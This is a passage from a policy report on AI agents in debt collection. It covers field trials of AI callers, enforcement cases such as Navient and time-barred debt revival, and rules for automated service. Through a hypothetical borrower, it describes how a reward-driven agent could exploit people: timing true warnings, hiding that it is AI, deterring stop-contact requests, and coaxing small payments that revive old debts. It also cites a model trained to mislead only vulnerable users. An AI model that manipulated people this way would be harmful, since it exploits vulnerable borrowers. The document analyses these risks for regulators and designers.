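Two Dutch collection agencies randomly assigned debtors to either an algorithm or the agency's usual practice. *Where's my money?* (van de Geer, Wang and Bhulai, 2018) reports the smaller trial, in which the algorithm estimated each debtor's chance of settling before legal action. Calls then went to the people whose chance would rise most with one more call. Among 921 debtors, average recovery was 65% with the algorithm and 57% without it, and the algorithm needed 21% fewer calls. The share of debtors who paid in full was 63%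 with the algorithm and 59% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small.

The algorithm called people more often if they had picked up the phone before or had contacted the agency themselves. This makes sense for an agency with limited staff, but it means that debtors who cooperate get more calls, and those who notice have a reason to stop answering.

*Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) reports a larger trial with 7,839 borrowers that began in June 2020. An algorithm chose whom to call in one group and collection officers chose in the other, while the same people made all the calls. The algorithm's group had higher repayment with fewer calls. The algorithm used notes that collectors had typed after earlier conversations, and these notes contained clues to why a borrower wasn't paying. By month nine, Dana's agent would have far more such clues,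 which it could use to offer her the right plan or to find the pressure she is least able to resist.

Neither trial varied the horizon. *When Less Is More?* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) did, using records of small loans, but did not test the resulting policies on borrowers. The lender's collectors usually followed a strict sequence of harsh actions, such as telling a borrower's social contacts about the missed payment. An algorithm that optimized each installment separately cut these actions by 49%. One that optimized the whole loan cut them by 60% and had the higher estimated recovery, but it was gentle in the early installments and harsher in the late ones. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which an agent did best by dealing honestly at first and pressing near the end. A lender that looked only at the total number of harsh actions would see an improvement and miss the increase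 in harshness over the course of the loan.

### AI callers against human callers

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese online finance company that used AI to call borrowers directly. The company lends mostly to people under 30 and charges most of its borrowers 24% interest a year. The AI has a recognizably synthetic voice. It asks the borrower to pay within two hours, sorts the answer into one of seven categories and replies from a script. If the borrower has no money, it may suggest borrowing from family or friends. It also warns of damaged credit and may mention calling the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues.

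One of the company's rules created a natural experiment. AI callers keep a case almost permanently if the borrower has no more than 300 yuan (about 42 dollars) of principal left, while larger debts go to human callers by the sixth day after the due date. Someone who owes 299 yuan should be much like someone who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the threshold probably comes from the difference in callers. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Choi and colleagues checked that borrowers' age, sex, education, credit score and overdue amount did not jump there.

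The company also ran a deliberate experiment. Each month it took a random tenth of the larger debts whose borrowers were late for the second time and split them in half, for a total of 147,424 cases. AI callers handled one half from day 2 to day 5 before people took over, and people handled the other half throughout. The table shows the percentage of the overdue amount the company had recovered by each date, after discounting later payments at 24% a year.

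| Days past due | Just under 300 yuan: AI throughout | Just over 300 yuan: humans by day 6 | Random half: AI for days 2–5, then humans | Random half: humans throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 20.6 | 18.0 | 26.8 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 38.9 | 51.0 |
| 10 | 58.1 | 65.8 | 61.2 | 63.5 |
| 30 | 73.3 | 82.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| 90 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 79.0 |
| 360 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

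When AI permanently handled the calls on small debts, the company collected nine percentage points less after a month and almost five points less after a year. The early gaps at the debt-size threshold probably understate the difference between AI and human callers, because AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above it. In the randomized experiment, AI callers were 12 points behind human callers by day 5. Human callers made up most of that gap within days, but 0.7 points were still uncollected after a year, or roughly ten yuan (a dollar and a half) on the average overdue amount of 1,523 yuan.

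Part of the human advantage came from phoning borrowers' emergency contacts, which many borrowers would dread. Until April 2022, human callers did this far more often than the AI, and by day 4 the difference was 19 percentage points of all calls. The company then stopped all such calls before day 5. Over the period up to day 4, the AI's deficit was 13.3 points before the change and 9.4 points after it. Other things may have changed at the same time, but shame in front of parents and colleagues probably explains some of the drop, and callers who cause that shame look better when performance is measured in money.

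AI calls also cost the company almost nothing, which offsets much of the deficit. When Choi and colleagues subtracted callers' pay, the gap on small debts stopped being statistically significant after about eight months. But cheap calls can be hard on borrowers. Human callers made far less effort on older debts, while the AI kept making almost two calls a day for a year to people who still hadn't paid debts of about 40 dollars.

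### Promises to a machine

Both kinds of caller try to get a spoken promise to pay, because people dislike breaking promises. Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower answered on day 2.

| | AI caller | Human caller |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower promised to pay | 44% | 65% |
| Paid something that day, after a promise | 34% | 54% |
| Paid something that day, without a promise | 22% | 28% |

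The AI got fewer promises, and borrowers were less likely to keep them. This is more striking because a promise to the AI meant paying the same day, whereas a promise to a person allowed until the end of the next day. However, the AI recorded some promises that borrowers never made. A research assistant read 100 transcripts that the AI had marked as containing a promise and found no promise in 16 of them. Borrowers who promised may also have been more likely to pay anyway, so the table doesn't measure how much a promise increases the chance of payment.

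Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine carries less moral weight. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) offers some support from a survey experiment in which 3,514 people in eleven European countries read a scripted phone call about an unpaid bill, with either a human or an AI assistant. Those who read the human version reported feeling more judged (2.40 against 2.09 on a five-point scale). They also rated the human slightly higher for fairness and empathy, but trust did not differ. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a collection firm. Participants didn't need experience of debt, and both scripts ended with an agreed plan, so the survey can't predict how people react when a real call goes badly.

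If borrowers feel less judged by a machine, that may make AI collection both kinder to them and less profitable. An agent rewarded for the money it collects would then gain by making Dana feel judged again. It could do this without saying anything false, for instance by reminding her of each promise she had broken since January.

### A year of missed payments

Borrowers whom AI had called first also missed more of their later installments. They missed the next one 62.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for those called only by people. The difference was 1.9 percentage points at the sixth installment and 1.3 points at the twelfth (50.5% compared with 49.2%).

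A weak start doesn't usually have such lasting effects. Borrowers first called by a human on a weekend initially paid less than those first called on a weekday, but the difference disappeared within days. The same was true of borrowers whose first caller was inexperienced. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact from an AI may be damaging in a way specific to AI, but they acknowledge that even their weakest human callers did much better than the AI. A human caller as ineffective as the AI might therefore have done the same harm.

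The later missed payments may have another explanation. The company generally kept each borrower's assignment for future late payments, so someone whom AI called first in March would usually hear from AI first again if they paid late in August. The figures for later installments may therefore reflect repeated AI calls, or the expectation of them, as well as the original four days. That would make the result less surprising, and also more relevant to an agent in a long relationship because borrowers would be learning over months what happens when they don't pay.

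On either explanation, the experiment estimates how much contact changes a borrower's later conduct. The effect was one or two percentage points over a year, and it cost the lender money. An operator that judged its callers on a year of results, rather than five days, would see this later loss as well as the first one. It would then have a reason to repair the relationship, either by treating borrowers better or by making them more compliant.

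### How far the results apply to newer agents

The Chinese calls began in April 2021 and covered debts that became overdue before December 2022, so these callers predate language-model agents. Their scripts did not change as a debt grew older. The company upgraded the software five times, mainly to improve its understanding of speech. The largest gain, across several versions, was a three-point rise in collections over the first five days. Human callers then had less left to collect on day 6, and the lasting damage did not shrink.

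Current language models are far more flexible in conversation than a script with seven branches, so the size of the gap in 2021 is poor evidence about collectors in 2026. Published tests of language-model collectors are still mostly simulated negotiations, such as those in the DebtBench benchmark from *Everyone is unique*. *Can AI help people assess the trustworthiness of promises?* (2024), a registered field experiment with a collection agency in the Philippines, tests whether AI can help judge debtors' promises. It covers only that judgment, but a collector that could recognize empty promises would know which debtors to keep pressing.

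Neither the AI nor the human callers in the Chinese comparison resembled an agent that manages a long relationship with one person. The AI followed a script, and human callers rarely kept a borrower for long. During the first ten days, a case went to a different caller every day unless the borrower promised to pay, which let the caller keep it for one more day. Callers earned more if they collected more, so they had an incentive to press borrowers, but they had little chance to benefit from anything that took months. An AI agent that kept Dana's account for a year would have that chance.

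Other experiments that Choi and colleagues cite suggest tactics such an agent might use. Karlan and co-authors found that text messages improved repayment of small loans only when they named the bank manager who had previously served the client. Lenders may thus profit from familiarity with a client. Luo and co-authors found that AI callers could sell loan renewals as well as skilled people, but that their success fell by 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were AI. An agent rewarded for results would therefore gain by hiding that it is an AI, unless its operator or the law prevents this.

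### Borrowers who steer the lender

Borrowers also learn what makes a lender give way. In October 2008 the American mortgage company Countrywide settled state governments' lawsuits over alleged deceptive lending and agreed to ease the terms of risky "subprime" mortgages for borrowers who were at least 60 days behind. The news came out about two months before the offers began, so up-to-date borrowers had time to react.

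*Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) compared Countrywide's borrowers with similar borrowers at other companies. Countrywide's monthly delinquency rate rose by about 0.54 percentage points, or 10% in relative terms, immediately after the announcement. That is roughly one extra delinquency per 185 borrowers each month, so the great majority did not respond in this way.

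Three details in the 2011 version of the paper suggest that many of the extra defaults were deliberate. The increase was largest, at over 20%, among people who seemed least likely to default, such as those with plenty of unused credit on their cards. Countrywide's borrowers also kept paying their cards and second mortgages, which the settlement did not cover. Fixed-rate borrowers with good credit, who did not qualify for the program, showed no increase. This was not a randomized trial, but a general worsening of people's finances would not easily explain that pattern.

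Countrywide's borrowers learned a public rule from the news, whereas Dana would learn her agent's rule by dealing with it. The Chinese lender may forgive late charges for borrowers who are more than ten days overdue, so a borrower who discovers this can gain by waiting. An agent that offers its best plan only after two missed payments would also teach borrowers that they can gain by waiting. The lender might see waiting for this reason as manipulation, but a person who uses an announced rule to escape a deceptively sold loan has done nothing obviously wrong.

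An agent that maximizes money could stop borrowers from gaming its rule by hiding or repeatedly changing what triggers a concession, but then Dana couldn't tell whether to accept today's plan or ask for a better one. Borrowers can game a published rule if it depends on something they can do on purpose, such as missing a payment. Mayer and colleagues discuss checking each borrower's income and circumstances instead, but warn that such checks take time and may come too late to save a home. AI could speed up these checks by reading payslips and bank statements. A lender could then publish a rule based on hardship, which is harder to fake than a missed payment.

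### Costs outside the lender's records

An experiment with random assignment and a year of payment records can measure precisely how much more a lender collects, but not where borrowers got the money. If a borrower takes the AI caller's suggestion and borrows from a sister, the payment looks the same in the records as one made from wages.

Medina (2021), in *Side Effects of Nudging*, could follow some of these costs because the experiment ran on a Brazilian platform where people manage their finances, including credit cards and bank accounts. The trial's registration, *Selective Attention in Consumer Finance* (Medina, 2018), describes the design. All 26,069 users in the trial had recently paid a late fee on a card. A control group received no messages. One group received notices shortly before their payment was due, and another also received earlier messages encouraging them to set money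 aside. The messages ran for two billing cycles in late 2015.

Reminders reduced late fees by 14% but increased overdraft fees by 9%. Users who had overdrawn their accounts in the past paid 5% more in total fees, while the rest paid 15% less. Medina suggests that a reminder can make one bill seem more important than it is. The messages were not deceptive, and a card company that saw only its own accounts would have concluded that they helped everyone.

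The same result also supports personalization. An agent that could identify users who tend to overdraw could stop reminding them, or suggest checking their balance first. Dana's assistant would have a reason to do this if its score included all her fees. The lender's agent would sometimes have the necessary information, but it would have no such reason, because her card payment arrives on time and the overdraft fee goes to her bank.

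An early result can mislead even within one product. In *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers*, Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024) tested a nudge that changed which payment arrangements credit-card customers chose and improved some early measures, but did not change the longer-run financial outcome that policymakers cared about.

A trial in sub-Saharan Africa also measured borrowers' welfare. For *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues worked with a digital lender to study borrowers who were 90 to 150 days late. One group received an offer to repay in four weekly installments, a second learned that they could borrow again once they had repaid, and a third received both messages. A comparison group got ordinary reminders on the same days. The researchers also observed borrowers whom nobody contacted, so they could separate the effect of a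 plan from the effect of a reminder.

The share of borrowers who paid anything rose from 16% with reminders to 25% with a repayment plan, and the chance of settling the whole debt rose by 41%. Reminders accounted for up to 69% of the total increase in settled debts over no contact, and the plan accounted for at least 31%. About 80% of those who repaid in full then took another loan from the same lender. This gave the lender a customer and the borrower renewed access to credit, which may help the borrower or start another debt.

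Apart from restoring that access, the plans did not improve borrowers' welfare. The notices about future loans did not raise repayment on average, and they may have increased stress and made people feel less financially secure. To a lender looking only at its accounts, the notices would seem useless but harmless, because the signs of harm came only from the survey of borrowers.

But the notices were true, and many borrowers needed the information. At the start of the trial, 59% of those surveyed believed that the lender would permanently refuse them new loans if they repaid late, although it had just dropped that policy without announcing it. An agent scored on repayment would have no reason to correct this belief, and one scored on borrowers' stress might have a reason not to. Neither score rewards helping borrowers understand their choices, and the trials of callers and call schedules did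 not measure that understanding.

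## What law and enforcement cases record about collectors and loan servicers

Regulators can demand call recordings, pay policies and pricing data, which help explain why a borrower took a particular plan and whether she understood what it would cost. A lender's accounts don't show either. The regulators' cases mostly concern human staff and older software, but like the AI agents in this report, the firms dealt with the same customers for years, and some of those customers couldn't leave. Regulators tend to investigate firms they already suspect, so an enforcement case can show that abuse happened but not how common it is.

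### Repeated forbearance at Navient

In January 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, sued Navient, then the largest student loan servicer in the United States. A servicer collects payments and handles requests for relief, often on loans that somebody else owns. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray on the Navient Enforcement Action*, Cordray pointed out that student borrowers can't easily take their business elsewhere, however badly the servicer treats them.

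Borrowers who had trouble repaying federal loans could ask for an income-driven plan or for forbearance. An income-driven plan sets the monthly payment by income and family size, and the payment can be zero. For the first three years, the government covers any interest on subsidized loans that the payment doesn't cover. The government also forgives any balance, subsidized or not, that remains after 20 to 25 years of payments. After a forbearance, the servicer can add the unpaid interest to the principal, so the borrower then owes interest on that interest too. Forbearance makes sense for someone between jobs but is usually a bad choice for someone whose income will stay low.

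The CFPB (2017) alleged that Navient steered borrowers with lasting hardship into forbearance because it was cheaper to arrange. A representative could set it up by phone in minutes, generally without paperwork. An income-driven plan required an application, tax documents, sometimes several long conversations, and a new form every year. Navient paid its representatives partly on their average call time, so explaining the better plan could cost them money. In a separate lawsuit, Illinois quoted a former employee who said the company paid bonuses for calls shorter than six minutes. InvestmentNews' *Student loan borrowers may have accrued billions of dollars in avoidable interest* reports that investigators in that case reviewed call recordings and found that half the time, staff didn't mention income-based plans.

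According to the CFPB's complaint, between January 2010 and March 2015 Navient put more than 1.5 million borrowers into two or more consecutive forbearances totaling at least a year. More than 520,000 of them had four or more. By the end, Navient had added nearly $4 billion of unpaid interest to the principal of the 1.5 million borrowers, or about $2,600 each. Over half of the Navient borrowers who needed relief and were eligible for an income-driven plan qualified to pay nothing each month.

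Navient denied steering anyone. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2019) argued that forbearance and income-driven repayment often go together. A borrower who is behind can't join an income-driven plan until the overdue amount is dealt with, which usually takes a forbearance, and federal rules don't let a servicer enroll anyone in such a plan over the phone. Interest can build up under an income-driven plan too. The CFPB had named only fifteen borrowers as examples. Navient's lawyers had questioned fourteen of them under oath, and by Navient's account all had received information about income-driven plans.

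These objections are serious enough that nobody should treat the whole 4 billion dollars as avoidable. But a need to clear arrears or finish paperwork would explain one short forbearance better than four in a row. According to the complaint, nearly a quarter of the borrowers who eventually joined one of the main income-driven plans with a payment of zero had also been in forbearance during the year before, most of them more than three months before they joined. Neither side's evidence settles what representatives usually said, since the CFPB's totals don't record conversations and fourteen people are too few to represent 1.5 million.

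In its own defense, Navient cited a borrower whom it had emailed at least eight times by August 2016 to say that he might qualify for a payment of zero. He then phoned to ask for more time, and the representative gave him a forbearance without mentioning income-driven plans. Navient emailed him about those plans again straight afterward, and he enrolled four months later. A supervisor testified that the representative should have mentioned the plans and that the call was not consistent with company policy. An operator could similarly send Dana accurate notices of every plan while her agent learned to steer the conversations in which she chose one, and an auditor who read only the notices would find nothing wrong.

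The court refused to dismiss the case in 2017 and refused to decide it in Navient's favor in 2021, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Navient Corporation, Navient Solutions, Inc. and Pioneer Credit Recovery, Inc*. The case ended in September 2024 with an agreed order instead of a trial. The order required Navient to pay $100 million to borrowers and a $20 million penalty, and banned it from most federal student loan servicing. Navient (2024) said that it did not agree with the allegations and had already stopped servicing and buying federal student loans. In 2022, 39 state attorneys general had announced a $1.85 billion settlement with the company, which the CFPB says covered predatory lending as well as steering.

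*Checks Are Going Out to Student Loan Borrowers Harmed by Navient* (2026), a notice from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports that payments to borrowers under the federal order were only starting in February 2026. The alleged steering dated back to July 2011. An agent scored on a year of results would not learn to avoid a penalty that arrives so late, so the operator would have to include the legal risk in the reward or forbid the conduct.

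Navient's alleged incentive also worked much faster than the one in the pressure example, since paying staff by the length of a call rewards them within minutes. A longer horizon wouldn't necessarily have helped. Suppose, using invented figures, that forbearance takes five minutes of staff time every six months, while an income-driven plan takes an hour to set up and 15 minutes to renew each year. Over three years, forbearance takes 30 minutes and the plan takes 90. Forbearance scores better at every horizon up to three years because the score leaves out the borrower's interest charges.

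AI could remove much of this incentive, because an agent can explain a plan and help fill in the forms at any hour for very little money. It could also notice when a borrower asks for her third pause in a row, which is good evidence that her problem isn't temporary. But an operator would recreate the incentive the CFPB described if it scored its agent on short conversations or on the share of cases closed without staff.

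### How 20 dollars can revive an old debt

US states limit how long a creditor has to sue over an unpaid debt, often to three to six years. After that, the debt is "time-barred", but in almost all states the borrower still owes the money, and collectors may still ask for it by letter or phone. In many states, the right to sue returns if the borrower makes a partial payment or acknowledges the debt, according to a CFPB report on tests of disclosures to borrowers.

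In a hypothetical case, a man last made a payment on a $2,400 debt seven years ago, and his state gives collectors six years to sue. A collector who sues him can't win if the man points out that the deadline has passed. The collector asks whether he could manage just $20 to show good faith, and the man pays. If his state lets a partial payment restart the six-year period, the collector has six more years to sue him for the remaining $2,380.

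New York's tax system valued a warrant by the levies it made possible, and an agent that plans the same way would include the value of the lawsuit that this payment allows. If suing over such debts brings in 30% of the balance on average after costs (another invented figure), the 20 dollars are worth 734 dollars to the collector. An agent scored on this month's receipts would count only the 20 dollars. A longer horizon makes an agent more dangerous here, and a year of records helps it find the smallest request that a particular person will accept.

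Several remedies that researchers have proposed for preference shifts would miss this tactic. The man's tastes and habits are the same as before, so a penalty for changing them wouldn't apply. His legal position has changed, though, because of a single decision that he might have made differently with one more sentence of information.

The CFPB's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020) proposed requiring disclosures from collectors who knew or should have known that a debt was time-barred, but the final rule left them out. According to the NCLC, the bureau said instead that a collector might decide it needed to disclose the possibility of revival to avoid breaking the law. The rule, which took effect in November 2021, prohibits collectors from suing or threatening to sue over time-barred debts. Consumer Reports' *CFPB rule holds debt collectors to higher standard on time-barred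 debt* welcomed a stricter standard for judging whether a debt is too old, but objected that collectors may still pursue such debts.

In *Pantoja v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled against a collector whose letter did not warn that making a part payment, or even promising one, could restart the time limit for suing the borrower. Whether a collector must give this warning depends on where the borrower lives. JD Supra's *Federal Court Dismisses Class Action Alleging Solicitation for Payments on Time-Barred Debt* describes a case in which a court found the warning unnecessary because, in New Jersey, a promise to pay restarts the time limit only if it is unconditional and in a signed writing. In Mississippi and Wisconsin, the debt itself ceases to exist when the time limit expires.

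The traditional argument for letting a partial payment revive a time-barred debt is that someone who pays part of a debt acknowledges it and implies that he will pay the rest. That is reasonable if he knows what his payment means, but a collector profits most from people who don't. A mandatory warning would help, though an agent could still learn when people are least likely to read it. If small payments no longer revived debts, the collector would lose that gain, and nobody would have to judge how the agent obtained the payment.

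### Higher prices for loyal customers

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that home and car insurers offered new customers low prices, then raised them at successive renewals, a practice known as price walking. This is closer to the problem of a long-relationship agent, because insurers aimed the increases at customers they expected to stay. Some also made it harder to leave, for instance by making automatic renewal difficult to cancel.

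In its September 2020 market study, the FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders were paying high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion, or £200 each, if they had paid the average price for their level of risk. The FCA collected data from across the market, so its study gives some evidence of how common the practice was, unlike a case against a single company.

The insurers profited from price walking by predicting who would tolerate an increase, and each renewal gave them better evidence. They didn't have to change anyone's preferences. In the earlier formal models, too, a firm can push the remaining customers harder once those who object have left. An agent that also talked to customers could influence their decisions, for example by making switching sound risky or by reminding them of the offer on the day they were busiest.

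Since January 2022, FCA rules have barred insurers from quoting renewing home or car customers more than they would quote equivalent new customers through the same sales channel. Firms must also make it easy to cancel automatic renewal. People who used to switch every year lose out, because insurers have less reason to offer them bargains funded by loyal customers' higher prices. The rule's main advantage is that a regulator can check compliance by comparing two prices, without having to prove that the insurer manipulated a customer or intended to exploit loyalty.

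Lenders could face a similar test. An auditor could take Dana's income, balance and arrears, remove nine months of data on how she responds to messages, and ask what repayment plan the agent would offer on her finances alone. If Dana's actual offer is worse because the agent has learned that she accepts the first plan she hears, the agent is giving her worse terms for being predictable. The rule would have to let the agent use her history to offer a better plan, for example after learning that she can't manage payments early in the month. It would also cover only the terms of the plan, since there is no standard to compare a message's tone against.

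### Limits written for human collectors

The main US law on collectors, the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, bans harassment, false or misleading statements and unfair practices. It may not protect Dana, because it generally covers outside firms that collect debts for others and usually doesn't cover a lender that collects its own loans in its own name. The Navient case reflected this division. The CFPB used the 1977 law against the company's collection arm, Pioneer Credit Recovery, but brought the steering claims under the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010.

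That later law does cover Dana's lender. It bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices, but it sets no fixed limit on calls, and a borrower can't sue under it herself. Its definition of abuse includes taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests, as Navient's lawyers set out in their 2019 filing. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, because a gentle agent that had spent nine months telling Dana it was there to help would have encouraged that reliance. It's uncertain whether a court would find it reasonable for a borrower to trust her lender's software. The argument seems stronger for an assistant that she pays for.

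Outside collectors face more specific limits under the CFPB's Regulation F. The regulation presumes that a collector is breaking the law if it calls about a debt more than seven times in seven days, or calls again within seven days of speaking to the person about it. The Chinese lender's AI callers made almost two calls a day, nearly twice the weekly limit. But a collector could stay within that limit and still call a borrower who never answers 364 times a year. The limit doesn't count texts and emails, though the general ban on harassment covers them too.

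Collectors also must not contact people at times the collectors know are inconvenient, and the law presumes that any time before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. is inconvenient. The true warning that Dana's agent sends at 7 a.m. on payday would probably be unlawful if an outside collector sent it. An agent could comply by waiting an hour, and the warning would work almost as well if her rent goes out at noon. Borrowers can tell a collector that certain hours are inconvenient, but Dana would first have to realize that the hour mattered.

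Dana could also tell an outside collector in writing to stop contacting her. The collector may then write only to confirm that it is stopping or to warn of a specific step such as a lawsuit. This is the strongest US limit on a persuasive agent, because the agent can't avoid it by changing its wording or timing. But the request doesn't cancel the debt, and it may make a lawsuit more likely. An agent scored on how much it collects would benefit from keeping Dana just content enough, or just worried enough about court, that she never makes the request.

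| Limit | What it controls | What an adaptive agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on deception | Whether a message misleads | Which true facts to stress, and when |
| US presumption on calls | Number and spacing of phone calls | What each call is about, and the use of texts |
| US limit on hours | Contact at night and early in the morning | The most effective of the 13 remaining hours |
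| US right to stop contact | Nearly all further messages | How to discourage the borrower from using it before she does |
| UK renewal-price rule | Price compared with a new customer's | Wording, timing and the effort of leaving |

British and European rules put more duties on the lender itself. The FCA requires lenders to treat customers in arrears with forbearance and due consideration. Lenders may not pressure customers to borrow more to repay, so the Chinese AI caller's suggestion of asking family or friends for money would be risky in Britain. Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to work toward good outcomes for customers, support their understanding and monitor the results. In the European Union, a 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to apply from November 20, 2026, requires lenders to have procedures for offering reasonable forbearance, where appropriate,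 before they go to court.

These duties handle personalization better than a cap on calls does, because they apply to whatever the agent comes up with. If Dana lived in Manchester, her lender would have to ask whether its plans left people like her able to pay their rent. But someone has to judge whether the lender gave "due consideration" or delivered "good outcomes", usually long after the conversation, and the lender holds most of the evidence. A cap on calls is cruder, but a borrower can check on her own phone whether the lender has exceeded it.

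### Rules written for AI

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behavior and significant harm is likely. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

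Both bans apply whether distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't need to prove that an agent or its developer meant to manipulate anyone. The Act's preamble also says that harm may accumulate over time, so in principle a year of small pushes could count. The mention of economic situation plainly fits people in arrears. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave bad advice only to the most vulnerable 2% of its users, which is close to what the second ban describes.

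The payday warning would still be a difficult case. A regulator would have to show that the timing distorted Dana's choice and probably did her significant harm, but a true message sent at a permitted hour looks ordinary by itself. The evidence would have to come from the agent's policy across borrowers. If the agent sends the same warning to better-off borrowers at random hours but to poorer ones just before their rent is due, that comparison would be much stronger evidence than any transcript. It would be easy for the lender to produce but nearly impossible for an outsider.

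Most American rules aimed at AI service agents instead guarantee customers a way out of the conversation. From January 1, 2027, California will require businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or book a callback, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The fine is up to $5,000 per violation. The callback must be scheduled within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. Smaller lenders and many start-ups would fall below the revenue threshold.

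New York City's proposal, published on October 20, 2026, has no such threshold. According to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service is all or substantially all automated. Companies would have to offer customers the option of dealing with a person and avoid sending them in circles. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 from the third violation. The city scheduled a hearing for November 19. The rule's start date depends partly on how many comments the city receives, and companies would then get time to adapt.

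Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that the city would also treat it as deceptive to use an automated system without telling people at the start that they are not dealing with a human. That would remove one profitable tactic, since AI callers in an earlier experiment sold far fewer loan renewals when they disclosed that they were AI. The rule would do less in a relationship that lasts for months, because by March Dana already knows she is talking to software and may have come to like it.

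A right to reach a person helps people who know they have a problem, but not a borrower who is satisfied with a bad plan. The helpless borrowers in the simulated negotiations with GPT-4o, for example, would have had little reason to ask for anyone else. Navient's representatives were already people, so the right would have helped a Navient borrower only if the representative had time to explain the better plan.

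Commercial arrangements can discourage handing customers to a human. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. Its clients avoid paying for failures, but Zendesk earns more when its AI keeps the customer. The number of conversations finished without a human can reflect good service or obstruction, depending on whether the customers' problems were solved.

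According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary from November 2026, New York's proposal would require companies to count the cases resolved without a transfer to a person, and the contacts from customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. A high number of quick returns would suggest that the system was closing cases without solving them. But the commentary points out that the required logs wouldn't show whether customers who reached a person got their problem fixed. The 72-hour window is also too short for debt. A borrower whose payment plan fails will usually come back a month later, when the next installment is due, and the log would record her as a new contact.

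## What recommender platforms learned from optimizing for long-term use

Search engines, social networks and video apps deal repeatedly with far more people than any debt collector does. Their recommender systems choose which posts, videos, ads or notifications each person sees, and the companies test changes to these systems on random groups of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what experts from 15 platforms know about such tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year. A typical test lasts between three days and three months, although the companies care most about results over a quarter or a year. The few tests that last longer show what changes when a company considers longer-term results.

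### How Google measured what ads taught people

People learn to ignore ads after seeing many poor ones and to look at them after seeing good ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this learning on its search pages.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Google shows 10% more ads. In the first week people click on each ad as often as before, so total clicks rise by 10%. If the extra ads are poor, people gradually skip more ads. Once they click on each ad 12% less often, total clicks are about 3% lower than before the change (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968). If Google had relied on a one-week test, it would have adopted a change that loses money.

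Running the same test for longer doesn't solve the problem, because seasons and other updates to the site also change how many clicks the extra ads bring in, often by more than the learning does. Google therefore compared people who saw the same ads but had different histories. In one design, a group saw the extra ads for months and then went back to the ordinary page. Any remaining difference between this group and everyone else had to come from what its members had learned.

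That design produces no result until the end, so Google added a second one. Every day it chose a fresh random set of browsers, showed them the extra ads for that day only, and compared them with the browsers that had seen the extra ads all along. Both sets saw the same number of ads that day, so a difference in clicks again reflected the ads they had seen before. In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had seen.

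Google acted on these results. In 2011 it changed its ad auction to give more weight to people's satisfaction after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for users and the business.

A lender could use the same comparison. After nine months, it could send an identical message to borrowers who had dealt with the agent throughout and to a random group who had received only plain reminders. If the groups responded differently, dealing with the agent had probably changed the borrowers, though the lender would have to count those who had since paid up or defaulted. The comparison wouldn't show whether the change was bad for the borrowers, since some changes, such as learning to ignore poor ads, are useful.

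Showing fewer ads was profitable for Google because people could ignore its ads without losing anything, but it may be less profitable for other platforms. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of ads, and the users spent only 6% more time on the site. A platform whose users tolerate ads this well has little reason to show fewer, even if it plans for the long term.

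### What long holdouts found about notifications and content

A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company keeps on the old version of a product for months or years. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook keeps such a group out of its experiments to measure the combined effect of many changes. Because the group experiences the same holidays and news as other users, any difference between them is probably due to the changes.

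Facebook used a long comparison of this kind when it stopped sending some people its less relevant notifications. At first, these people spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year they spent more. This is probably because sending fewer notifications immediately reduces visits, while trust in the remaining ones takes months to build. Sigerson and colleagues list other cases in which the early effect was the opposite of the long-term one.

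| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook ranks posts with fewer checks on quality | About 0.4% more posts seen after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |
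| Bing deliberately makes its search results worse | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

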